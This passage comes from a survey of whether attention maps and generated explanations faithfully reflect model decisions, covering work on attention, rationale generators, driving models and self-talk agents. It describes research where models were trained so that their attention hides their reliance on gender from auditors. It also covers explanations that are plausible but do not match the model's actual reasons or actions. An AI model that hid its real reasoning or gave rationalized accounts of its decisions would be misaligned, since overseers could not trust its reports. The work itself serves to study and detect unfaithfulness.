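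Tutek and Šnajder instead trained the model to keep information about each word in that word's state. One version, which they call tying, penalizes the squared distance between a word's state and its input vector. Another hides 15% of the words and trains the model to predict them from the states. The table shows the effect of tying on F1, in percentage points, and how much F1 fell when they shuffled the trained attention weights.

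| Task | Ordinary F1 | Fall after shuffling | F1 with tying | Fall after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| Long film reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| World or business news | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| Baseball or hockey messages | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

With tying, the model's decisions depended much more on where the weight went, and F1 fell by about one point or less. This rules out the case where almost any heat map would fit the same output. It doesn't show that a large weight on a word's state reflects the word itself, because the penalty only reduces the mixing between states. Tutek and Šnajder say that their methods are not foolproof. They also define the relevant words as those a human reader would pick, so their standard of faithfulness partly depends on plausibility.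 Both remedies produce a new model, so they can't explain a decision that an ordinary LSTM has already made.

Penalties on attention can also change the attention map more than the reasoning. In *Iterative Recursive Attention Model for Interpretable Sequence Classification*, Tutek and Šnajder (2018) trained a model that attends to a sentence several times. After each round, the model adds a summary that later rounds can also attend to. They hoped to see it work through a negation or a contrast in stages. In the example they show, all three rounds of attention fell on the same word, and the model gave its summaries no weight. They added a penalty for overlap between rounds, but noticed that a model could satisfy it by attending to the words once and then only copying the summary forward. A reader could then mistake three different maps for three steps of inference when the model had made only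 one.

### Weights trained to mislead

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could exploit this gap on purpose. The researchers trained models to classify short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians, using data in which gender strongly predicted the profession. An ordinary LSTM was right 96.4% of the time and gave half its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr". Without those words, accuracy was 93.3%. The researchers then penalised attention to the gendered words during training. The words' share of the attention fell below 0.1%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the model must still have been using gender.

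Three graduate students looked at biographies highlighted by attention weight and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of predictions when the highlighting used the ordinary model's weights, and for none when it used the manipulated weights. They rated the manipulated highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for how well it captured what drove the predictions, not much below the original's 3.00. The group was tiny, but its members agreed almost perfectly.

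The LSTM could keep using gender because the information had already spread to neighbouring states. Pruthi and colleagues showed this on biographies that they had labelled male or female by their pronouns alone. After training, they set the attention on every pronoun to zero, and the LSTM still classified over 99% correctly. A model with no encoder dropped to about 50%, which is chance. When the pronouns' weights were small but above zero, that model had kept the pronouns influential by making their vectors much larger. An auditor who inspects only the weights would miss both routes, but deleting the pronouns from the text, as in an ordinary erasure test, would expose both.

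### What hard attention guarantees

Jain and Wallace considered hard attention a promising alternative because the inputs such a model selects are responsible for its output "by construction". This is true of a glimpse model like RAM, which never processes pixels outside its glimpses. Changing those pixels therefore cannot change the label, as long as the random draws that place the glimpses stay the same.

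The guarantee weakens if another part of the model has processed the whole input, because the choice of location can then carry information. For example, a selector that reads an entire film review and passes one token to a classifier could learn to pass a comma from every favourable review and a full stop from every unfavourable one. The classifier would do well, and the highlighted token would be all it received, but the reason for its verdict would lie in words the selector did not highlight. Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu's glimpse model has a mild version of this problem, since its overview of the image helps to choose coordinates that the classifier then receives.

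What a selection excludes also depends on what the model selects from. A model that selects one LSTM state excludes the other states, but the selected state may still contain information about other words. The hard-attention captioning model of Xu and colleagues selects among vectors from a convolutional network, and each vector already draws on the surrounding pixels. A model fully excludes the unselected parts of the input only when it selects from the raw input.

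### Agents that play games and drive

An agent acts many times a second, so its attention maps can be watched as a video, and viewers may read intentions into them. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent for 57 Atari games in which soft attention is the only route from the screen to the part that chooses actions. An LSTM's previous state generates four queries, each query produces a map of weights over the screen, and the four weighted sums go back into the LSTM. The agent's median score was 407% of a human player's, compared with 285% for the better of two agents without this bottleneck. On a set of seven games, replacing the state-dependent queries with fixed ones lowered the median from 541% to 275%.

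To check that attention did more than accompany the agent's behaviour, Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into the underwater shooting game Seaquest, at a time and place where none ever appears. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only a picture, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is better evidence than an attention map alone, because the experimenters changed the input and the agent's behaviour changed in response. The test shows that the agent's attention and actions respond to a new enemy, but not what else influenced the shot. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be an incomplete explanation. A convolutional network and a recurrent layer process each frame before attention is applied, so the values at one location may include information from nearby locations and earlier frames.

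Mott and colleagues also interpret the maps more boldly, describing the agent as scanning possible routes in Ms Pacman and as setting "trip-wires", spots of attention that trigger a move when a ball or bullet crosses them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test such claims, collecting 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used heat maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, beyond describing where it was looking, but only three came with any further experiment. None of the nine claims based on attention maps had been tested further.

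Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and heat maps are bright around it, so researchers had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall from left to right, and then the ball and paddle as well, but the pattern of brightness did not carry over to the new tunnel in either case. They made their maps by blurring parts of the screen and measuring the effect on the agent's output, so the result is not direct evidence against attention as an explanation. But with either kind of map, researchers make the same inference from a bright area to what the agent has learned. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses, and then changing the state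 of the game to test them.

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Kim and Canny used a network with attention over camera images to compute a steering angle. Some of the attended regions had no influence on the steering, so they removed attended regions from the input and kept on the attention map only those whose removal changed the angle. The filtered map can still omit a cause that attention never highlighted, because the method only tests attended regions.

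### Later evidence

Later work has mostly narrowed the question to particular tasks and models. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study in which attention agreed with other measures of importance, and with human judgement, on tasks that involve two texts, such as a question and a passage, but not on tasks with a single text. One possible reason is that a question-answering model must find the part of the passage that fits the question, whereas a single-text classifier can often work with equal attention weights. Jain and Wallace, however, found lower correlations between attention and gradients for question answering (0.17 to 0.30) than for most of the classification tasks. Whether attention counts as an explanation therefore seems to depend on the test as well as on the task.

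*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested how well attention maps help people understand a model and reached the conclusion stated in its title. This result concerns usefulness more than faithfulness, since a map could be accurate and still not help people understand the model.

Attention maps can easily suggest the wrong cause for a model's decision, as a recent experiment on language models illustrates. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a model sometimes uses a word it has been told not to use. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention at the moment of decision was nearly the same whether the model failed or obeyed. The forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it obeyed, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% both times. Someone who saw only a failure might wrongly conclude that the model had attended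 to the word and neglected the prohibition. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal, which shows where information could have come from but not what the model did with it.

The same caution applies to looped transformers. Pruthi and colleagues mention evidence that ordinary transformers also mix information heavily between positions as it passes through their layers. In a looped model, a large weight on a word's position in the second pass may reflect information that came from other positions during the first. To find out whether the word itself mattered, a researcher would have to change it and run all the passes again.

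## Text generators trained to justify a model's decisions

A heat map can show where a model's attention fell, but not which property mattered there. In the mid-2010s, researchers began attaching text generators, which can describe that property in a sentence, to image classifiers and later to driving systems. The generator is usually an LSTM that writes one word at a time, like the captioning model of Xu and colleagues, but it also receives signals from the model whose decision it is meant to explain.

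### What the generator receives and what it learns

These signals, s, can include the decision model's image features, its recurrent state, its attention map and the label it predicted. Training compares the generator's output with sentences that people wrote and minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, s)

where wₜ is the t-th word of the human sentence. A word to which the generator gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.11.

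The designer also chooses whether the gradients of this loss reach the decision model. If they stop at the generator, the decision model stays frozen and its decisions don't change. If they reach the decision model, they change its features to make the human sentences easier to predict, and the generator then explains a different model from the original.

The main objection to this approach is that this loss does not measure whether the text matches the decision model's reasons. Suppose one classifier correctly recognises oystercatchers by their bills and another by the wet sand. The human-written target explanation is "because of the red bill" in both cases, and the generator trained on the second classifier can learn that sentence from the label alone. More training data would make its sentences sound more human without making them more faithful to the classifier. Later designs differ mainly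 in what they add to connect the text to the decision model.

### Sentences that identify the species

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. Its text generator receives the predicted species and 8,192 features from the second-to-last layer of a bird classifier with 84% accuracy. Each photograph had five written descriptions, but the writers had not been asked why the bird belonged to its species. A generator trained only on these descriptions tends to produce sentences such as "this is a white bird with grey wings", which fit many species.

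To get more specific sentences, Hendricks and colleagues trained a second network to name the species from a sentence without the photograph. During training the generator writes a whole sentence w̃ and receives the reward R(w̃) = p(C | w̃), the probability that the second network gives to the correct species C. Picking a word is not a differentiable operation, any more than cropping a glimpse is, so they used REINFORCE again. The complete gradient is

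∇L − λ R(w̃) ∇log p(w̃)

where λ sets the weight of the reward. If "a black bird" earns 0.02 and "a black bird with a red eye" earns 0.40, training reinforces the second sentence twenty times as strongly.

The sentences became more specific. Their similarity to human sentences about the same species was 52.3, compared with 35.3 for a captioning model that had neither the label nor the reward. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photographs, and the full version narrowly had the best average rank (2.78, against 3.11 for the captioning model).

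The reward measures whether a sentence would identify the species to a network trained on human sentences, not whether the image classifier used the features that the sentence mentions. When Hendricks and colleagues supplied the wrong label, "painted bunting", with a photograph of a cliff swallow, the generator mentioned colours that were not in the picture. They call their system a justification system, which gives evidence compatible with a decision, and distinguish it from introspection, which explains how the model reached the decision.

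A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), splits each explanation into phrases about the bird's attributes and uses a separate model to check whether each phrase fits the image. This check can catch a mention of a colour that the bird doesn't have, but it would accept the oystercatcher's red bill even if the classifier hadn't used it, because the bill is in the photograph.

### Two attention maps, one to answer and one to explain

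Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected sentences that people had written as explanations. For 18,030 pictures of human activities, annotators received the correct label and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..". A second collection gives reasons for the answers to questions about images. The researchers' model computes one attention map from the image I and question Q, uses it to produce an answer ŷ, and then computes another map to explain that answer:

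α(answer) = softmax(f(I, Q))

α(explain) = softmax(g(I, Q, ŷ))

The text generator receives the image features weighted by the second (explaining) map, combined with the question and the answer. The training data doesn't mark the right regions, so the human-written sentences are the only training signal for where the explaining map should point.

The first paper on this design, *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), accepts that the two maps may differ and presents this as useful, since a user can compare them. The 2018 paper compared both maps with regions that people had marked as the evidence, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement. On questions, the answering map scored 0.22 and the explaining map 0.34. On activities, the scores were 0.01 and 0.39. Training on human sentences had moved the explaining map toward the regions people would mark,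 while the map behind the decision highlighted other regions, almost entirely so for activities. A reader who saw only the explaining map would therefore find it more convincing even though it is less relevant to the decision.

In a shorter paper of the same title, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2017) compared a frozen answering model with one that was also trained on the explanation loss. This training doubled the correlation between the answering model's attention map and a record of where other people had looked while answering questions, from 0.14 to 0.28. The map's correlation with the regions people marked as evidence stayed at 0.23, so it is unclear whether learning to write human reasons made the model decide more like people do.

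Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the model had answered correctly. The participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. Explanations raised their accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0% on questions and from 51.5% to 80.5% on activities. These gains are less impressive than they look because the generator receives the model's answer and its sentence often reveals that answer. If the question is whether the water is calm, a participant can infer from "because there are waves and foam" that the model answered no, but not how it reached that answer.

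### Filtering the human sentences

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, tried to remove human explanations that do not fit the model. Their answering module divides a picture into as many as 80 objects, computes an attention weight for each and stays frozen while the explanation module trains. For every human explanation they use Grad-CAM, a method that estimates from gradients how much each object contributes to an output. They apply it once to the answer and once to the explanation, and compare the two lists of contributions:

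S = cos(contributions to the answer, contributions to the explanation)

Suppose the answer "surfing" depends on the surfer by 0.8 and on the waves by 0.1. An explanation in which the surfer contributes 0.6 and the waves 0.2 has a score S of 0.98, while one with contributions of 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.23. The threshold was 0.3, so only the first explanation would stay in the training data. The loss also includes 1 − S, which trains the generator to base its explanation on the objects that the answer depends on.

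About 30% of the human explanations failed this test at the end of training. Wu and Mooney suggest that either those explanations give reasons the model did not use, or the explanation module never learned to connect their words to the right objects. Without the filter, a generator would train on these explanations too.

The average score S of the generated explanations was 0.38 with randomly chosen training sentences, 0.45 with filtered ones and 0.56 with the extra loss. Since training directly increases S, the last figure was bound to rise. A better check used LIME to find the objects that influenced the answer and measured how closely they resembled the objects in the explanation. With two objects, the similarity was 0.60, 0.65 and 0.71 for the same three conditions. The method therefore helps, but training on random human sentences already produced most of the similarity. Matching objects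 also doesn't show that the reasons match, since "because the bird has a red bill" and "because the bird has long legs" both point to the bird.

*Faithful Attention Explainer* (Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci, 2024) feeds an image classifier's feature maps through an attention module to an LSTM, which writes the explanation. For each word, the module computes attention weights αₜ from the words so far. During training, a second network that also processes the later words produces weights ᾱₜ, and the loss includes the difference Σₜ |αₜ − ᾱₜ|. This alignment helps each word refer to the right part of the image, but it does not compare either set of weights with the classifier's own evidence.

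That connection comes from a step Rong and colleagues call attention enforcement, which replaces the generator's attention with the classifier's Grad-CAM map when the system is in use. In one example, the new sentence added "a white belly", which the map highlighted and the earlier sentence had left out. Rong and colleagues use the same map to measure the sentence's faithfulness. They find the part of the bird nearest the map's peak, check whether the sentence mentions it, and compare the wording with human phrases for that part. Enforcement raised this score from 39.4 to 44.3 on birds, and from 28.4 to 29.8 on a small set of activity pictures.

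In another experiment, they replaced the classifier's map with a record of where people had looked, and the system wrote equally fluent sentences about those regions. The generator describes whatever region it is given, so its text can be no more faithful to the classifier than the map is. Even with a perfect map, the generator describes what a person would notice in that region, which may not be what the classifier used.

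### A driving controller and its explainer

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built the fullest version of this idea around a recurrent attention model. Their controller takes the latest four frames from a dashboard camera, and a convolutional network turns them into a grid of 12 × 20 = 240 feature vectors. Soft attention, guided by the previous state of an LSTM, gives each location i a weight αₜᵢ and combines the vectors into a weighted average yₜ. From yₜ, its LSTM state and measurements such as the current speed, it predicts the car's acceleration âₜ and change of course ĉₜ. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on spread-out attention:

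L(control) = Σₜ [(aₜ − âₜ)² + (cₜ − ĉₜ)² + λ_c H(αₜ)]

H is the entropy of the attention weights, so a larger λ_c concentrates the map on fewer regions. This makes the map easier to read but the driving slightly worse. Raising λ_c from 0 to 100 increased the average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

The explainer is a second LSTM. It receives an attended image vector for every moment of a clip, together with the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. Before generating each word, it computes weights over the moments, so that a word can refer to something a few seconds earlier. It outputs a description, such as "the car slows down", and an explanation, such as "because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red".

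Kim and colleagues compared three ways of supplying the image vectors. With strong alignment, the explainer uses the controller's own vectors yₜ and has no map of its own. With weak alignment, it computes its own map α′ₜ, and an extra loss pulls that map towards the controller's:

L(align) = λ_a Σₜ Σᵢ αₜᵢ (log αₜᵢ − log α′ₜᵢ)

The alignment loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two attention maps, which is zero when they are identical. If the controller's weights are 0.7 on a traffic light, 0.2 on a car and 0.1 on the sky, an explainer with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.09, and one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 has a divergence of 1.17. In the third version, the explainer has its own map and no alignment loss, and the researchers call its output rationalizations. They trained the controller first and froze it before training the explainer, so the alignment loss changed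 only the explainer's attention, and the human-written sentences could not affect the driving.

The explainer's target sentences come from the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset, which has 6,984 videos covering 77 hours of driving and over 26,000 annotated actions. Annotators imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote what the driver was doing and why. Each sentence is therefore one person's guess about a human driver's reasons, but the explainer learns to produce such sentences for a neural network's decisions.

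The table gives CIDEr-D, which measures how many phrases a generated explanation shares with the human one and gives more credit for unusual phrases. It also shows the number of explanations, out of 250, that at least two of three human judges considered correct.

| Explainer | λ_c | CIDEr-D | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 0 | 62.24 | not tested |
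| Strong alignment | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 0 | 64.19 | not tested |
| Weak alignment | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

Weak alignment did best, but only rows with the same λ_c can be compared fairly. At λ_c = 0, strong alignment added 0.25 points and weak alignment added 2.2. The rest of the improvement came with sparser attention maps, for which the researchers did not report an unaligned explainer. A video captioning model with attention but without the controller's outputs scored 52.74, so information about what the car did seems to have helped the explainer more than information about where the controller attended. In the human evaluation, weak alignment and no alignment differed by five clips out of 250.

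### Whether aligned attention is introspection

Kim and colleagues call an explanation introspective if it draws on the system's internal state, and a rationalization if it justifies the system's behaviour afterwards. They add that introspective explanations represent causal relationships between input and behaviour, which is a much stronger requirement.

Strong alignment meets the first definition, since the explainer works from vectors that the controller computed. Weak alignment meets it less clearly. After training, the explainer computes its own map, and nothing forces it to match the controller's on a new video. Even the unaligned version receives the predicted acceleration and course, so the two categories are not sharply separated.

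Neither version meets the causal requirement. Kim and Canny had shown a year earlier, by removing attended regions, that a region can have a high attention weight without influencing the driving. Kim and colleagues left filtering out such regions to future work. Agreement between the two maps doesn't show what in a region the controller responded to. If both highlight the car in front, the controller may have responded to its brake lights, its distance or the shadow beneath it, but the explainer will write what instructors usually write about cars in front. The controller's decision also depends on its LSTM state and the current speed of the car it drives, which don't appear on the map and which the explainer doesn't receive.

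Alignment can still improve a sentence. In one clip, the controller's attention fell on a vehicle ahead. The aligned explainers wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned one wrote that it was turning right. But every score in the study measures agreement with human sentences or human judges, as the researchers acknowledge when they say that alignment improves plausibility. The explanations are attention-aligned, but whether they are introspective in the causal sense remains unproven. Testing that would have required erasing the red light from a video and checking whether the controller still braked.

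### Contradictory explanations

If a generator produces reasonable sentences without a stable set of reasons behind them, it should sometimes contradict itself. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for contradictions in a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. They reversed each of the model's explanations by deleting "not" or by rewriting it in a form typical of a different answer. A second network, trained to generate inputs from explanations, then generated a new sentence that might lead the model to produce the opposite explanation.

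One description was of a man snowboarding in midair. The model classified "A guy is outside in the snow" as following from the description and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." It classified "The guy is outside" as contradicting the description and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs. After removing duplicates and allowing for unnatural inputs, Camburu and colleagues estimate that 443 remain, a success rate of about 4.5%. They had found none in three searches by hand. The method counts a contradiction only if the model produces exactly the expected wording, so the true number is probably higher.

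A contradiction between a model's explanations proves that something is wrong but doesn't identify the fault. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that generates an explanation stating that there is a dog in a picture for one question, and an explanation stating that there is no dog for another. The model may have detected the dog only the first time, in which case both explanations are faithful and the detection is at fault. In the model they tested, a separate network computes the answer from the explanation alone, so "Snowboarding is not done outside" did lead to the wrong answer, and the fault lies in the decision process. The explanation cannot show why the generator produced that sentence.

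### Whether labels and explanations depend on the same things

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5, a transformer, to write an answer followed by an explanation, using human examples of both. Such a network could learn the two tasks separately, without using the same information for each, so they devised two tests to detect this.

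The first adds random noise to the input and checks whether answers and explanations break down at the same noise level. When asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun", with a sensible reason, until the noise reached a variance of 20, when both the answer and the reason became nonsense. The pattern was similar across three datasets.

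The second test uses gradients to find the words that matter most for the answer, masks them, retrains the model and measures whether the explanations get worse by more than they do when random words are masked. It then repeats the procedure with the words that matter most for the explanation and measures the effect on the answers. Masking the important words made both the explanations and the answers worse.

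T5 passed both tests, and Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that it has a property that is necessary for faithful explanations but does not guarantee them. A failure would have been more informative, because both outputs come from the same encoder, and enough noise will garble both even if the explanation has nothing to do with how the model chose the answer. The explanation also comes after the answer, so the model can write it to suit the answer. In a related experiment, another network could recover the correct answer from 62.0% of the explanations that T5 wrote along with an answer, but from only 53.5% of those written by a version that had never trained on answers, which suggests how much the answer helps.

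The bird classifier that relies on sand could pass the second test too. If people always photograph oystercatchers on beaches, and the generator infers "red bill" from the sand, then the sand affects both the label and the sentence, even though the sentence wrongly gives the bill as the reason for the label.

### Driving models that write their reasons first

Newer driving systems often combine the controller and explainer in one vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and produces both text and a trajectory (the planned path). The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some of these models generate the text and the trajectory separately from the same visual features, so the text may only explain the action after the fact. Others generate the text first and let it influence the trajectory, which has its own problems.

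Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that write before they plan. They edited a model's own text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. From this they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase:

Δ = distance(path with edit, original path) − distance(path with paraphrase, original path)

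They measured each change in the path as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path by an average of 3.3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it by 15.7%. These two models needed some text, but its meaning had little effect. Changing the meaning had a larger effect on Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, at 14% to 19%.

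The researchers also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text announced a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. AutoVLA's text therefore has high correlational faithfulness but little causal faithfulness, in Roy and colleagues' terms, while Alpamayo-1.5's text has some causal influence but does not reliably match the path. The final position is a crude measure, since a car that nudges around a parked truck on a bend may end up on either side, but AutoVLA's results show that text and path can agree closely by this measure.

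When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had named as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned it, which is better than a generator that repeats stock phrases would do. But the path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left and drove almost the same path as before. The reverse also happens. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites a finding that small changes to the image could alter the actions of an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, even enough to cause a collision, while its stated reason stayed the same.

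Answering questions about a scene well does not guarantee good driving either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects were causing the car's behaviour and what would happen if those objects changed. The ten driving models among them also planned paths for the altered scenes. Accuracy on the questions was not correlated with accuracy on the paths. Ten models are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but a model's answers about causes were clearly a poor guide to its driving.

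Training can make a model's text match its actions more closely. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and found that its paths often improved when its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to detect mismatches between the scene, its description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path, and used its judgements as a reward. This improved their faithfulness score by 4% over the leading alignment method and by 18% over training on path errors alone. The model also became 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to artificial images of rare events, which is stronger evidence because it depends on changed inputs and not only on matching text.

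Foutter and colleagues' reward is still based only on the model's text and behaviour, not its internal computation. They prove that, assuming a critic that makes no mistakes, if the path is computed through the written steps, those steps must be consistent with one another and with the path. They point out that the converse does not hold, because a model can compute its path directly from the camera images and still write a perfectly consistent justification.

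## Making the explanation part of the computation

A text generator attached to a finished model can be wrong without affecting the model's decisions. Some designers therefore make the decision depend on the explanation. They restrict a model to intermediate results that people can read, or they train it to rely on its own reports.

### Networks built from named modules

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) built a network from modules with different functions and compared it with the MAC network, which repeats the same units at every step. Both answer CLEVR questions about computer-generated scenes. At each step, the modular network's controller, which is similar to MAC's control unit, gives weight to some words of the question and selects one of nine modules. For "how many objects are right of the blue object?", the Find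 module produces a map that highlights the blue object, the Transform module turns it into a map of the objects to the right, and the Answer module computes the number from that map.

The modules pass only such maps to one another, so a person can inspect every intermediate result. MAC passes on a memory vector, which a person can't read in the same way.

The network selects modules much as soft attention does. It runs all nine at every step and takes a weighted average of their results, so backpropagation can train it from the answers alone. An earlier modular network chose one module outright at each step, and its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 69.0% when it was trained without correct module sequences supplied by people. In the trained network of Hu and colleagues, one module typically received over 98% of the weight. Running only that module at each step lowered accuracy by less than four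 percentage points, so a list of the top modules leaves out little of the computation.

To find out whether the modules helped people, the researchers showed crowd workers the maps and the highlighted words from 200 examples per model. The workers rated how clear the reasoning was, from 1 to 4. In a separate test, they predicted whether the model had answered correctly, without seeing its answer. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

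| Model | Accuracy on CLEVR | Clarity | Correct predictions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.9% | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |
| Modular, trained on answers only | 93.0% | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| Modular, also trained on people's module sequences | 96.5% | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |

People found both modular networks much clearer than MAC, although MAC's 12 steps gave them more to follow, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence on prediction is weaker, because only the network trained on answers alone let people predict reliably better than chance, and the three intervals overlap. The network with the clearest reasoning also had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to imitate the human sequences while solving the problem in some other way. Module names are similarly unreliable as explanations, because designers choose a name like "Find"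 for what they intend the module to do, but training determines what it computes.

### A readable memory

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes an agent for text adventure games whose memory is a set of facts. A language model answers questions about the game's text, such as what the player is carrying, and the agent stores the answers as triples like ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩. The agent computes attention weights over these facts when it chooses an action. A template then turns the facts with the most attention into a sentence that explains the action, such as "egg is interactable" for "take egg".

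People preferred these explanations to those of other systems, and the agent played as well as the best comparable agents. But the agent chooses each action using the sum of two encodings, one of the stored facts and one of the game's latest text, so the text can affect an action without appearing in the explanation. The weights on the facts also raise the same doubts as any other attention weights. For actions that only help much later, such as picking up a lamp long before reaching a dark place, the system analyses saved games afterwards, so that analysis plays no part in the original choice.

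Roy and colleagues object more generally that explicit structure requires a designer to rebuild the model around a form chosen in advance. This takes knowledge of the subject, and the form that people can read may not work best for the task. Their method, Causal Self-Talk, leaves the agent's memory as an ordinary list of numbers and also trains the agent to use readable messages.

### Why an agent does not use a re-routed report

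In the re-routed design, the decoder's report z returns to the agent with the next observation x:

mₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₜ)

Training gives the agent little reason to use the report. If the decoder g always gives the same report for the same state, then zₜ = g(mₜ), and

f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₜ) = f([xₜ₊₁, g(mₜ)], mₜ)

The right-hand side depends only on the observation and the old state, so an update rule that uses those two directly can do as well as one that uses the report.

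The report may even be a worse source than the state. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, the agent receives a random sample from the decoder's probabilities. If the state supports a 90% probability that a key is in the kitchen and 10% that it is in the bedroom, one report in ten will name the bedroom, even though the state still contains the better estimate.

Roy and colleagues describe the report as a message with the same speaker and listener, so the listener learns nothing from it. Causal Self-Talk makes them differ by sending the message to an earlier state of the same agent. During training, it replaces the current state mₜ with the state mₛ from an earlier step s, but keeps the current message:

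m̃ₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₛ), with s < t

π̃ₜ₊₁ = h(m̃ₜ₊₁)

The tilde marks a state or policy that follows such a reset. Suppose the agent finds the key in the kitchen at step 200, and at step 300 training resets its memory to the state from step 0. That state contains nothing about the key, and the agent's current view shows only a wall, so the message "kitchen" is the only source of the key's location. The agent goes straight to the kitchen if its update rule uses the message, and otherwise has to search the house again.

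### Three ways to train the agent

A reset alone does not specify what the agent should do afterwards. Roy and colleagues tried three training targets.

The reinforcement learning version, CST-RL, resets the memory while the agent is acting, then lets the agent continue. It trains on the reward the agent collects afterwards, which raises the probability of using messages in ways that earn reward. In the experiments, each step had a 3% chance of a reset, or about 150 resets in an episode of 5,000 steps. Because these resets happen while the agent acts in the simulator, the method requires additional experience.

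Memory reconstruction, CST-MR, works on recorded episodes. It compares the state after a simulated reset with the state that the agent actually had, and adds their squared distance to the loss:

L(MR) = ‖m̃ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖²

When combined with an old state, the message must therefore help reconstruct the entire new state, including numbers that do not affect the agent's next action.

Policy distillation, CST-PD, also uses recordings but compares only behaviour:

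L(PD) = Σₖ γ(k) D(πₜ₊ₖ ‖ π̃ₜ₊ₖ), for k = 1, 2, …

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's original policy and its policy after the reset, and γ(k) sets how much each later step counts. Suppose an agent can only turn left or right, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under its original policy. If the probabilities after the reset are 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.04. Training therefore favours a message that lets the earlier agent recover the same behaviour, even if its state is different. In the experiments, every step counted equally until the next simulated reset, which came after about 33 steps on average.

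### The DaxDucks experiment

Roy and colleagues tested these methods in DaxDucks, a game in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains an identical duck with one of four invented names: dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork. The agent starts each trial in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." To learn a duck's name, it has to enter the room and face the duck. Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the right duck earns a reward. The game has a 10% chance of shuffling the names between trials, so an agent does best if it remembers where each name was and updates its memory after a shuffle.

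The agent had an LSTM memory with 512 units, and its messages came in two forms. One was a set of four one-hot vectors (lists of zeros with a single 1), each marking the room of the duck with a particular name. The other was a sentence about the duck in the current instruction, such as "The gavagai is in the red room." In both cases the decoder trained on the ducks' true locations, which the simulator supplied.

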